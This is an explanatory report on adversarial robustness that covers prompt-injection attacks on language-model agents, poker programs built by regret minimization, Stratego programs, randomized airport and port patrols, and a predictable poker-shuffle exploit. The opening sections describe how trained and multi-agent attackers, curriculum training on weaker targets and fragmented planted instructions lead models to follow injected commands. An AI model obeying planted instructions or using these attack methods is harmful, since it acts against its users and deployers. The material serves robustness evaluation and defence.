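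All of these figures come from the company that sells the model, though, and in the main tests the attacker is the one that supplied the training attacks. Any kind of attack that GPT-Red never finds will be missing from both GPT-5.6's training and those tests. League training has the same limit. The human attacks come from a different source, but they are a static list. The choice of attacker matters in other companies' tests too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions against comparing models by their results against Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, because Shade was trained against Anthropic's Claude models.

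GPT-Red had trained only on models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's results don't include Czempin and Gleave's harder test, in which a new attacker trains against the finished, frozen policy. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved."

### Attackers trained on the finished models

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), a group at Penn State and Purdue, ran roughly that harder test in *Climbing the Hill*. They trained a small open model to attack Luna and Terra, two of the three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and trained it directly against them. The attacker had access to the targets' answers but not their weights. OpenAI names the third model, Sol, as its most robust so far.

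At first it got nowhere. Two leading attack-training methods scored exactly zero against both targets. One of them was PISmith, the program that had drawn a blank for *RAISED*. Yin and colleagues explain why. The attacker makes a batch of $K$ attempts at the same task and learns by comparing those that worked with those that didn't. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that the batch contains both kinds is

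$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

If the attacker makes ten attempts per batch and each has a one in ten chance of success, about 65 percent of batches contain a success it can learn from. That share falls to about 1 percent when the chance is one in a thousand, and to zero when no attempt can succeed.

To fix this, the researchers started the attacker on an easier target. It trained first on GPT-5-nano, an older and weaker model, then on Luna, and then on Terra, so that at each stage it already won occasionally. The steps in difficulty had to be small enough. Without Luna, the attacker succeeded against Terra within ten attempts 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the full sequence.

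They then tried the finished attacker on models it had never trained against. The table gives its success rates on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 test cases in shopping, software and daily life:

| Target | Did the attacker train on it? | One attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
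| GPT-6-Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |

A standard fixed attack scored zero against GPT-6-Luna, so a static evaluation would have given that model a perfect result.

The figures for Luna and Terra are far higher than the one from OpenAI's own test. A customer who built a product on Luna after reading "below 4 percent" would be badly misled. Part of the difference may come from reasoning effort, which Yin and colleagues set to medium in their main tests and OpenAI set to roughly high. The benchmark also matters. On AgentDojo, the same attacker beat Terra in 30 percent of cases within ten attempts.

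For models the attacker hadn't trained on, the success rates are only lower bounds. For example, the attacker succeeded against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 in 35.5 percent of cases at first, and in 82.3 percent after further training on that model.

Another outside test supports OpenAI's claim of progress. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tests attacks that split a planted instruction into fragments, which the assistant has to piece together. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 67 percent of email cases, 44 percent of cases on the software site GitHub and 37 percent on the chat service Slack. The rates against GPT-5.6-Luna were 37, 7 and 0 percent. Every percentage in the detailed results is a multiple of one ninth, so the samples were probably small, but the drop is large and appears in all three settings. The outside tests therefore support OpenAI's statements that its newer models resist injections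 better than its old ones and that the problem isn't solved, but they don't support treating the best figure as typical of the whole family.

### Other companies' models

Google DeepMind's tests of its own models show a similar gap between familiar attacks and adaptive ones. By autumn 2026, human-written attacks from Gray Swan's public contest worked on recent Gemini models less than 1 percent of the time. Kurakin and colleagues then built an attacker from sixteen agents, in eight teams of two, that share notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts. Together, the agents can query the target up to 320 times per scenario.

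Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted the attack in 87 of 100 scenarios after 150 queries and in 66 at the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34 and 10 respectively, and three open-weight models resisted in five or fewer even at 150 queries. Argon was also the attacker in these tests. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked instead, Argon resisted in every scenario at 150 queries. A model that looks secure against current attackers may therefore be vulnerable to stronger ones later, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

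One of the smaller experiments compared attackers that could learn between scenarios with attackers that could not, against a target whose policy was frozen and so learned nothing from one scenario to the next. The attacking agents can draw on a list of strategies that have worked before. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with a list that stayed empty, the target resisted in 35 percent of scenarios. When the agents could add to the list after each success, it resisted in only 5 percent.

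These numbers probably overstate the practical danger. The planted instruction asked for a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood-pressure reading during a tutoring task. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether the model follows planted instructions at all, and a model might refuse to do something plainly harmful. They also switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini. With the filters on, a version of the attack succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries.

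Newer models are not reliably safer. *INFUSE* (2026) found that injections compromised GPT-5 in 26 percent of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8 percent. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises such as ciphers worked at most 0.2 percent of the time on the two models Franco tried them on. For two other families of attack, one of them an adaptive search, the success rate was 5.8 percent against Opus 4.8, 2.7 percent against Fable 5 and 8.2 percent against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise.

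Developers keep working on a model after release. OpenAI runs automated attacks on GPT-5.6 throughout its deployment, and when somebody reports a jailbreak, its staff reproduce it, fix it and test again. This shortens the time an attacker can use a known error, though it may not hinder the attacker much. Meta reported that Muse-Spark-1.3 resists injections better than version 1.2 did. But the attacker that Yin and colleagues had trained on version 1.2 still succeeded against the new release in 74 percent of cases within ten attempts, without further training.

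## Poker programs that randomize and repair themselves overnight

Much of the danger in poker comes from making predictable choices, and the right kind of randomness completely removes that part of the danger. Randomizing does little to protect a language model that follows instructions planted in the text it reads.

### How often to bluff

A simple example is the last round of betting in a two-player hand, with \$100 in the pot. Half the time the program has the best possible hand, and half the time it has a worthless one. Its opponent has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. The program can bet \$100 or check (decline to bet). If it checks, the better hand wins the pot. If it bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the \$100, in which case the better hand wins the pot and both bets.

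The program should always bet its strong hands. If it never bets its weak ones, an opponent who has noticed will fold to every bet, so the program wins \$100 with a strong hand and nothing with a weak one, for an average of \$50. If it bets every weak hand, the opponent will always call, so the program wins \$200 with a strong hand and loses \$100 with a weak one, which also averages \$50.

Let $b$ be the probability that the program bets a weak hand, and $c$ the probability that the opponent calls. A strong hand earns $100(1+c)$ on average. A bluff earns \$100 when the opponent folds and loses \$100 when the opponent calls, or $100(1-2c)$ on average. The program's overall average is

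$$\tfrac12 \cdot 100(1+c) + \tfrac12 \cdot b \cdot 100(1-2c) = 50\,[\,1 + b + c(1-2b)\,]$$

At $b = 1/2$ the term with $c$ disappears, and the program earns \$75 whatever the opponent does. At any other frequency the opponent has a reply that holds the program below \$75:

| Weak hands the program bets | Opponent's best reply | Program's average | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always fold | \$50.00 | \$25.00 |
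| 25% | Always fold | \$62.50 | \$12.50 |
| 50% | No reply helps | \$75.00 | \$0 |
| 75% | Always call | \$62.50 | \$12.50 |
| All | Always call | \$50.00 | \$25.00 |

At the equilibrium, one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who calls loses \$100 two times in three and wins \$200 the third time, so on average calling is no better or worse than folding. Knowing the frequency doesn't help the opponent, as with the fair coin in matching pennies, unless it can tell which bets are bluffs. When the program bets $B$ into a pot of $P$, it should bluff with a fraction $B/(P+B)$ of its weak hands, so with a \$50 bet into the same pot it should bluff with only a third of them.

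### Regret matching

Real poker has far too many decisions to work out this way, so programs find the frequencies by playing against themselves and keeping track of regret. Suppose a learner chooses among actions for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ it picks action $a$ with probability $\sigma_t(a)$, and $u_t(a)$ is what $a$ would have earned in that round. The regret for $a$ is the total it would have earned by always playing $a$, minus what its own mixtures earned:

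$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ u_t(a) - \sum_{b} \sigma_t(b)\, u_t(b) \Big]$$

The learner's regret $R_T$ is the largest of these values, which compares its earnings with those of the best single action in hindsight.

Regret matching is a simple rule for keeping regret low. In each round, the learner plays every action in proportion to its positive regret so far, and ignores actions with zero or negative regret. If no action has positive regret, it plays all of them equally often. Here are three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, against an opponent who happens to play rock, scissors and paper:

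| Round | Learner's mixture (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent | Learner's average payoff | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | Paper | −2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

After the first round, the learner's only regret is for paper, so it plays nothing but paper and loses to scissors. Rock would have earned 1 instead of −1, so the regret for rock rises by 2. After the third round, all three regrets are equal and the learner returns to an even mixture.

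Three rounds are too few to learn much, but regret grows slowly. If payoffs in a round differ by at most $L$ and there are $n$ actions, regret matching keeps $R_T$ below $L\sqrt{nT}$ whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, that limits regret to about 0.035 per round after 10,000 rounds.

Low regret leads to equilibrium when two such learners play each other in a two-player zero-sum game. Let $g$ be the first learner's average payoff per round, let $\bar\pi$ and $\bar\sigma$ be the two average policies, and let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the average regrets. No fixed policy could have earned the first learner more than $g + \varepsilon_1$ against $\bar\sigma$, so the value of the game $v^*$ is at most $g + \varepsilon_1$. By the same reasoning for the second learner, no opponent can hold $\bar\pi$ below $g - \varepsilon_2$. The exploitability of the average policy is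 therefore at most

$$\delta(\bar\pi) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

and it shrinks toward zero as the learners keep playing. The guarantee covers the average policy only. The policy in a single round can be as bad as the all-paper policy of round 2.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization, which dates from 2007, runs a separate copy of regret matching at each decision point in a poker game. A decision point covers all the situations a player can't tell apart, such as those that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. Treating each complete plan for the game as a single action and running regret matching on the plans would be impractical, because even Leduc poker, with only 288 decision points, has more than $10^{86}$ deterministic plans.

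In each practice game, the algorithm calculates what each action at a decision point would have earned. It weights the result by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead there, under the "counterfactual" assumption that the player had tried to get there. It then updates the regrets and the mixture at that point and moves on to the next. The regret for the whole game can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the individual decision points, so reducing each of them moves the average policy toward equilibrium.

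The program does all this learning before it plays an opponent. The developers then deploy a fixed table that gives the probability of each action at each decision point, and the program picks its actions at random according to those probabilities.

### Cepheus

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, which has two players, fixed bet sizes and about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points. Their program, Cepheus, used a variant of the algorithm that resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that did badly at first can be chosen again as soon as it does well. In the rock-paper-scissors example, scissors would have had a probability of one quarter in round 3 instead of zero. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines, and the resulting policy filled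 about 11 terabytes.

Cepheus has a measured exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the forced bets that start a hand. The researchers set the threshold for "essentially solved" at one thousandth of a big blind per hand by imagining someone who plays a perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. This player would still have a one in 20 chance of finishing behind, through luck in the cards, against a policy that loses at the threshold rate on average.

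Visitors to a public website could play against Cepheus and look up its policy. Among those who played at least 500 hands, the best fifth still lost 0.087 big blinds per hand, even though Cepheus never adapted to them.

Earlier limit poker programs show why it matters to measure exploitability directly. The best ones beat each other by tiny margins, but their exploitability varied widely. One 2009 program did better in matches than its predecessor but was more exploitable.

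### Errors that remain in no-limit poker

In no-limit poker, players may bet any amount they have, which makes the game far too large to solve directly. Developers therefore solved a smaller version and applied the solution to the full game. They grouped similar hands, so the program might treat a king-high flush and a queen-high flush as identical. They also allowed only a few bet sizes and rounded any other bet to a nearby one.

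Rounding bet sizes can lose money even for a program that randomizes perfectly. Suppose the program now holds the middling hand in the same bluffing game. The right calling frequency is $P/(P+B)$, which is 50 percent for a \$100 bet and 40 percent for a \$150 bet. If the program knows only the \$100 bet, it treats \$150 as \$100 and calls half the time. An opponent who bets \$150 with strong hands and never bluffs then earns an average of \$87.50, compared with \$80 against correct play. The opponent can exploit this error repeatedly without predicting any single call, because the program calls too often.

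Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, estimated how much an opponent can win from such errors. Their method, local best response, plays against a program and can look up what that program would do with each of its 1,326 possible private hands. After every action, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand. It then picks the action that would have the highest expected winnings if nobody bet again. Since it makes only legal poker moves, its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

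The table gives its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The method simply checked or called in the first two betting rounds, because it did better when it waited:

| Program | Method limited to pot-sized and all-in bets | Method allowed 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
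| Test program that groups no cards | −536 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses only 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot and Act1 had placed second and third in that year's main computer poker competition, where the top three finished within 24 thousandths of each other. Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten it.

The last row helps separate the effects of the two kinds of approximation. The program in that row distinguishes all hands but knows only a few bet sizes. A full best response limited to those sizes won just 90, so the simpler method's result of −536 shows only that it missed the weakness. When the simpler method could use other sizes, it won 2,403. The competition programs lost heavily even to bet sizes they probably knew, which suggests that their grouping of cards was to blame.

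These figures overstate what a person at the table could win quickly, because the method reads the program's probabilities directly, while a human opponent would have to estimate them from play. Timbers and colleagues later generalized the method into the trained attackers they used on chess and Go programs.

### Libratus and its nightly repairs

*Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon University program that addressed both kinds of error. Libratus starts from a "blueprint", a policy computed in advance by running counterfactual regret minimization on a simplified game. The blueprint distinguishes every hand in the first two betting rounds but groups hands coarsely in the last two. When play reaches the third round, Libratus stops following the blueprint and solves the last two rounds in real time, without grouping any hands.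 If the opponent bets an unexpected amount, it solves again with that exact amount included.

Solving only the end of a hand is risky in poker, because the right play depends on which cards the opponent would have played to that point. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint, and an opponent could exploit that by playing differently. Libratus mostly uses a safer calculation, in which an imagined opponent chooses, for each hand it might hold, between playing on and taking a payoff equal to the hand's estimated value under the blueprint. A new policy that gives this opponent nothing to gain by playing on is no worse than the blueprint against any opponent, if the estimates are right. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimates are off by at most $\Delta$, exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest that re-solving could achieve.

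The tests used poker games small enough to measure exploitability exactly. In one game, the older method raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the safe method lowered it from 41 to 10. In another, exploitability was 1,465 when the program rounded an unexpected bet and 119 when it solved again after the bet.

Libratus still normally followed the blueprint in the first two rounds and rounded unusual bets. A third module repaired this part overnight. After each day of a match, it selected three opening-round bet sizes based on how often the opponents had used them and how far they were from sizes in the blueprint. It then computed responses to them and added those that were ready by morning. The opponents' search for gaps in the policy therefore helped determine which gaps were repaired.

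Most of these repairs should work against any opponent, because Libratus computed an equilibrium response to each new bet size. It did not try to model its opponents' mistakes, because a program that moves away from equilibrium to exploit somebody becomes exploitable itself. Some repairs assumed that the opponent would keep using the new size, and Libratus applied those only when the opponent did so most of the time. Libratus adapted to its opponents without any goal beyond the game, and its designers had fixed the schedule, the rule for choosing gaps and the method of repair in advance.

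In January 2017, four professionals who specialized in two-player no-limit poker played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. Their shares of a \$200,000 prize pool depended partly on their results. Libratus beat each of them individually and won overall by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals often aim to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker player.

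The margin is convincing evidence that Libratus was strong against skilled professionals who had weeks to look for its weaknesses. It doesn't show how much the nightly repairs contributed, because the professionals never faced a version without them. It also doesn't measure Libratus's exploitability, which Brown and Sandholm could calculate only in the smaller games.

One of their side tests shows how easily developers can trade robustness for better match results. When they deleted the blueprint's rarest actions, its result against an earlier champion program went from a loss of 8 to a win of 18, although both figures were within the margin of error. They warn that this pruning tends to help against opponents that don't adjust, but makes a policy more predictable and so more exploitable. The full version of Libratus didn't use pruning of this kind in the last two rounds.

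Developers still judge no-limit programs mainly by matches. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) lets researchers test their programs against a commercial one that its developers call state of the art. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), the commercial program beat Slumbot by 0.194 big blinds per hand over 150,000 hands. That is a large margin, but Slumbot's record shows that a program can do well in matches and still be highly exploitable.

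Other agents are trained to win more from weak opponents than equilibrium play would. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained one to do this in two miniature poker games. In Leduc poker, the agent nearly broke even against an equilibrium opponent.

### More than two players

The guarantee behind all these programs fails when a third player joins. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them \$1, and if all three match, nobody pays. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium, because each breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing alone. But if two players always show heads, a third who keeps tossing the coin is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of \$1 per round.

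The other two may have settled on showing heads without any agreement, because "everyone shows heads" is also an equilibrium. If they do cooperate, by secretly sharing a single coin toss, the third player loses \$1 per round on average whatever policy it uses. Brown and Sandholm give the risk of collusion as one reason researchers test programs on two-player poker. Programs can still do well in practice. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) recounts that a later program, Pluribus, extended Libratus's success to six-player tables. A strong record at such a table is evidence of how well the program plays against the opponents it met, but it doesn't provide the worst-case guarantee of a two-player equilibrium.

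### Stratego

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns an enemy piece's identity only when it fights one of their own. There are over $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em, so it is impractical to consider every hidden possibility, as Libratus does.

Recent programs for such games often don't use counterfactual regret minimization. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) measured exact exploitability in five large games over 7,000 training runs. They found that deep-learning methods based on counterfactual regret did no better than general-purpose reinforcement learning.

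*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learned by self-play with an added reward for staying random. The developers reduced this reward gradually. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play lost variety and often became easy to exploit. The finished program draws a new starting arrangement for every game. Before each move, it samples likely identities for the hidden pieces, plays out the candidate moves, adjusts its move probabilities slightly and draws a move from them.

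In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The developers told him that the program would not adapt to him, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him extra for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one. The result was much clearer than ROA-Star's in its 20-game series against StarCraft professionals.

An earlier Stratego program, DeepMind's DeepNash, had won 42 of 50 online games in 2022. Its opponents didn't know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed policy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it.

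Twenty games are probably too few for a person to find a rare losing line. In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, Niemeijer first played 50 games against Ataraxos without its move-by-move search and lost 26 to 21, with three draws. He then played 50 more against the version with search. It used the same starting arrangements and a similar style, which he had already studied, but he lost by more, 31 to 14 with five draws.

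*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports an even longer series in an online strategy game with hidden information. The agent ranked first every week for two months on the public ladder and won 189 of 256 games against one of the two strongest human players.

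## Airport patrols with a public method and a secret draw

Anyone could look up the betting probabilities of Cepheus, the limit poker program, but knowing them didn't reveal which action it would draw next. Police and coast guards have scheduled patrols on the same basis. An attacker may know the scheduling method and even the probabilities, as long as no outsider knows which patrol was drawn that day. The idea comes from military cryptography and is older than game theory.

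### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use over the telegraph. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "secrecy" he meant hiding the material parts of the system, such as tables, codebooks and machines. The third was that correspondents could remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The French army relied on a codebook at the time, and Kerckhoffs objected that any engagement could compromise it because so many people held copies. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy.

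Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern version in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*: a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public. The mathematician Claude Shannon phrased it as "the enemy knows the system." The principle doesn't require anyone to publish the method, and Petitcolas explains in a separate note that designers need only work as if it were public.

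For a patrol, the method is the procedure that produces the probabilities, and the key is the day's random draw. Kerckhoffs warned that an enemy who breaks one message can immediately read every other message in the same key, and that an army on a long campaign can't count on changing keys often. A patrol scheduler has an easier task, because making a new draw takes almost no effort and knowing yesterday's draw doesn't help an attacker. But if the police drew one week's schedule and repeated it every week, they would again have a fixed schedule.

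### One patrol and two sites

Suppose one patrol can guard only one of two sites at a time. A successful attack causes a loss of 4 at the first site and 3 at the second, while an attack on a guarded site fails and causes no loss. If the patrol always guards the first site, an attacker who has noticed this will attack the second, causing a loss of 3.

Now let the patrol guard the first site with probability $p$. An attack there costs $4(1-p)$ on average, and an attack on the second site costs $3p$. The attacker picks the larger, so the defender does best by making them equal:

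$$4(1-p) = 3p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{4}{7}, \qquad \text{expected loss} = \tfrac{12}{7} \approx 1.71$$

The attacker can know that the probability is 4/7 and still do no better. If somebody leaks the day's draw, though, the attacker always goes to the unguarded site. That costs 3 on four days in seven and 4 on the other three:

$$\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{3}{7}\cdot 4 = \tfrac{24}{7} \approx 3.43$$

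This is worse than the fixed schedule, which at least never leaves the more valuable site exposed. A plain coin toss between the sites does worse than the 4/7 schedule in both cases:

| Schedule | Loss if the attacker knows the probabilities | Loss if the attacker knows the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first site | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Guard each site half the time | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| Guard the first site 4/7 of the time | 1.71 | 3.43 |

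An occasional leak does less damage. If the attacker learns the draw on a fraction $\ell$ of days, and chooses the day of the attack without regard to leaks, the expected loss is $\tfrac{12}{7}(1+\ell)$. Randomizing beats the fixed schedule unless the draw leaks on more than three days in four. But an attacker who needs to succeed only once can wait for a day when the draw leaks, which raises the expected loss to $\tfrac{24}{7}$.

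### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Los Angeles International Airport has more roads and terminals than its police can watch at once. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police used to place a checkpoint according to a fixed, repeating sequence that ignored how valuable each target was. In August 2007 the police began a trial of ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California that randomizes checkpoints on the roads into the airport. In November they extended it to canine patrols in the terminals.

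*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the program. It models security as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the police) commits to a policy and a follower (the attacker) observes it before choosing a reply. The game isn't zero-sum, because even an attacker who gets caught may value the publicity.

In games of this kind, a leader can gain by letting the follower know its policy. Pita and colleagues give a small example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

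| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader does better with A whatever the follower does, so the follower plays C and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead publicly commits to tossing a fair coin between A and B, the follower averages 0.5 with C and 1 with D, so it plays D and the leader averages 3.5. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, the minimax theorem implies that committing first to the right mixture neither helps nor hurts the leader.

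Officers tell ARMOR how many checkpoints they can staff in each time slot. For each road, the program also needs estimates of the damage an attack by that route could do, what the attack would be worth to the attacker, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, which falls as traffic gets heavier. These estimates differ by type of attacker, since a well-financed group could do far more harm than an amateur. The police don't know which type they will face, so each type has a probability.

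Let $x_i$ be the probability that the police choose deployment $i$, and $p_l$ the probability of facing attacker type $l$. If that type attacks target $j$, the police receive $R^l_{ij}$ and the attacker receives $C^l_{ij}$. ARMOR solves

$$\max_x \sum_l p_l \sum_i x_i R^l_{i j_l} \quad \text{where} \quad j_l = \arg\max_j \sum_i x_i C^l_{ij}$$

Each type of attacker sees the police's probabilities and picks its own best target $j_l$, and the program looks for the probabilities that give the police the best result given those choices. The largest game that Pita and colleagues built had 784 ways to assign dogs to seven terminals. ARMOR's solver solved it with four types of attacker in under 80 seconds, while an older method could solve it for at most two types in 20 minutes.

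The program then draws a schedule from these probabilities. Suppose the police can staff checkpoints on two of three roads, where roads A and B matter a great deal and road C matters very little. ARMOR might choose A and B 70 percent of the time, A and C 15 percent, and B and C 15 percent. Road C then has a checkpoint on 30 percent of days, so an attacker can't count on finding it open.

Officers see the draw before they use it and can force a checkpoint, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots, for instance because they have a tip about a particular road. But overrides make the schedule more predictable. If officers forbid road C in the example, only the pair A and B is left, so the program schedules it every time. ARMOR therefore warns officers when they force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one, but leaves the decision to them. Taylor and colleagues report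 that in practice the officers didn't modify the schedules.

The same approach spread to other agencies. The Federal Air Marshal Service used a program called IRIS to assign marshals to international flights, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) evaluated another, GUARDS, for allocating airport security staff.

### Evidence from Los Angeles

Most of the numerical evidence for ARMOR comes from its own model. Pita and colleagues compared its schedules with uniform ones, which give every deployment the same probability. In the model, three canine units scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six scheduled uniformly. On one Friday, for example, the three units scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47. This supports weighting the probabilities by the value of the targets, as in the two-site example. But the calculation assumes both the payoffs and an attacker who reasons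 perfectly, so it can't show that either is realistic.

Taylor and colleagues, whose team included developers of ARMOR, also describe laboratory games in which paid volunteers tried to steal gold guarded by pirates. The volunteers stood in for the attackers and the pirates for the police. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform ones in every condition, whether the volunteers knew the pirates' probabilities exactly or not at all. The games are better evidence because real people chose the attacks, although paid volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

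Seven stops at the airport in January 2009 turned up firearms, including 22 in a single stop. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, or how many such stops the old schedule would have produced. The police had also received a larger budget and gone from one fixed checkpoint a day to several that moved, so even a clear increase in arrests could have come from the extra checkpoints. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that the arrests were not a controlled experiment.

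### PROTECT in Boston

The US Coast Guard began using a related program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, a paper by the developers and Coast Guard staff, explain that it drops the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker. Instead it assumes that the attacker usually prefers better targets but sometimes errs. If attacking target $i$ is worth $G_i$ to the attacker on average, the attacker chooses it with probability

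$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda G_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda G_j}}$$

When $\lambda = 0$, the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the attacker comes closer to always picking the best target. In the two-site example, if the patrol always guards the first site, an attack is worth 0 there and 3 at the second site. With $\lambda = 1$, the attacker chooses the second site about 95 percent of the time.

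In simulations where crews carried out patrols imperfectly, PROTECT's schedules held up better than those designed for a perfectly rational attacker. However, the simulated attackers followed the same formula that PROTECT assumes. An attacker who reasons better than the formula predicts could do more damage against PROTECT's schedule than against one designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

An and colleagues also compared real patrols before and after the Coast Guard adopted PROTECT. Before, crews patrolled much more on one day of the week than on another, and their attention to the most valuable targets varied from day to day. Afterward, the weekly pattern disappeared. The U.S. Coast Guard also says PROTECT eliminated patrol patterns and increased patrols to high-value sites. This is good evidence that the patrols became less predictable, which the program can control directly.

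The evidence that attackers noticed is much weaker. A Coast Guard team that assesses targets from a terrorist's point of view judged that deterrence had increased. Crews also began to report illicit activity. But the same team had given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, and An and colleagues credit the improvement to the guidance and the program together. There was no comparison port, and crews who receive new instructions may simply report more.

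Users also had trouble recognizing randomness. One asked whether the program was broken, because in a 60-day test no patrol had started at 4:00 in the morning or 4:00 in the afternoon. If each of 60 patrols starts at a random hour, the chance that a given hour never comes up is $(23/24)^{60}$, or about 8 percent, so on average nearly two of the 24 hours would have no patrol starts. An officer who filled such gaps by hand would make the schedule easier to predict.

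### Why deterrence is hard to measure

Measuring deterrence directly would require counting the attacks that people planned and then abandoned because of the patrols, which Taylor and colleagues call generally impossible. Turning the system off on some days for comparison would be impractical and possibly unethical, and attacks are so rare that the comparison might show nothing.

Other aviation security measures have the same problem. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2017), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the TSA could measure how well it detected and disrupted threats but not how well it deterred them. TSA officials said canine teams deterred attackers but had no data to support this. By August 2024, GAO (2024) had closed its recommendation that the TSA look for ways to measure deterrence. The closure shows that the TSA acted on the advice, but it is not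 evidence that patrols deter attackers.

The case for randomized patrols therefore rests mainly on the mathematics, the laboratory games and the disappearance of visible patterns. This evidence is enough to prefer them to a repeating schedule that anyone can learn by watching, but it doesn't show how many attacks they have prevented.

### When opponents can predict the draw

A random draw protects a system only if opponents can't work it out. In *How We Learned to Cheat at Online Poker* (1999), Arkin, Hill and colleagues at the security company Reliable Software Technologies described a poker program whose shuffles players could work out. ASF Software, which supplied the program to online card rooms, had published the shuffling method to show that the games were fair.

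A computer's "random" numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. A deck of cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possible orders, but this program's seed had only about 4.3 billion possible values, so most orders could never occur. The program took its seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which left 86.4 million possible seeds. By matching their clock to the server's, Arkin and colleagues cut the number of possible seeds to about 200,000.

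They could then try every remaining seed and compare the resulting shuffles with the two private cards and three shared cards a player sees early in a hand. There are about 312 million ordered ways to deal five cards, so a wrong seed is very unlikely to match all five. The matching seed revealed every opponent's cards and all the cards still to come.

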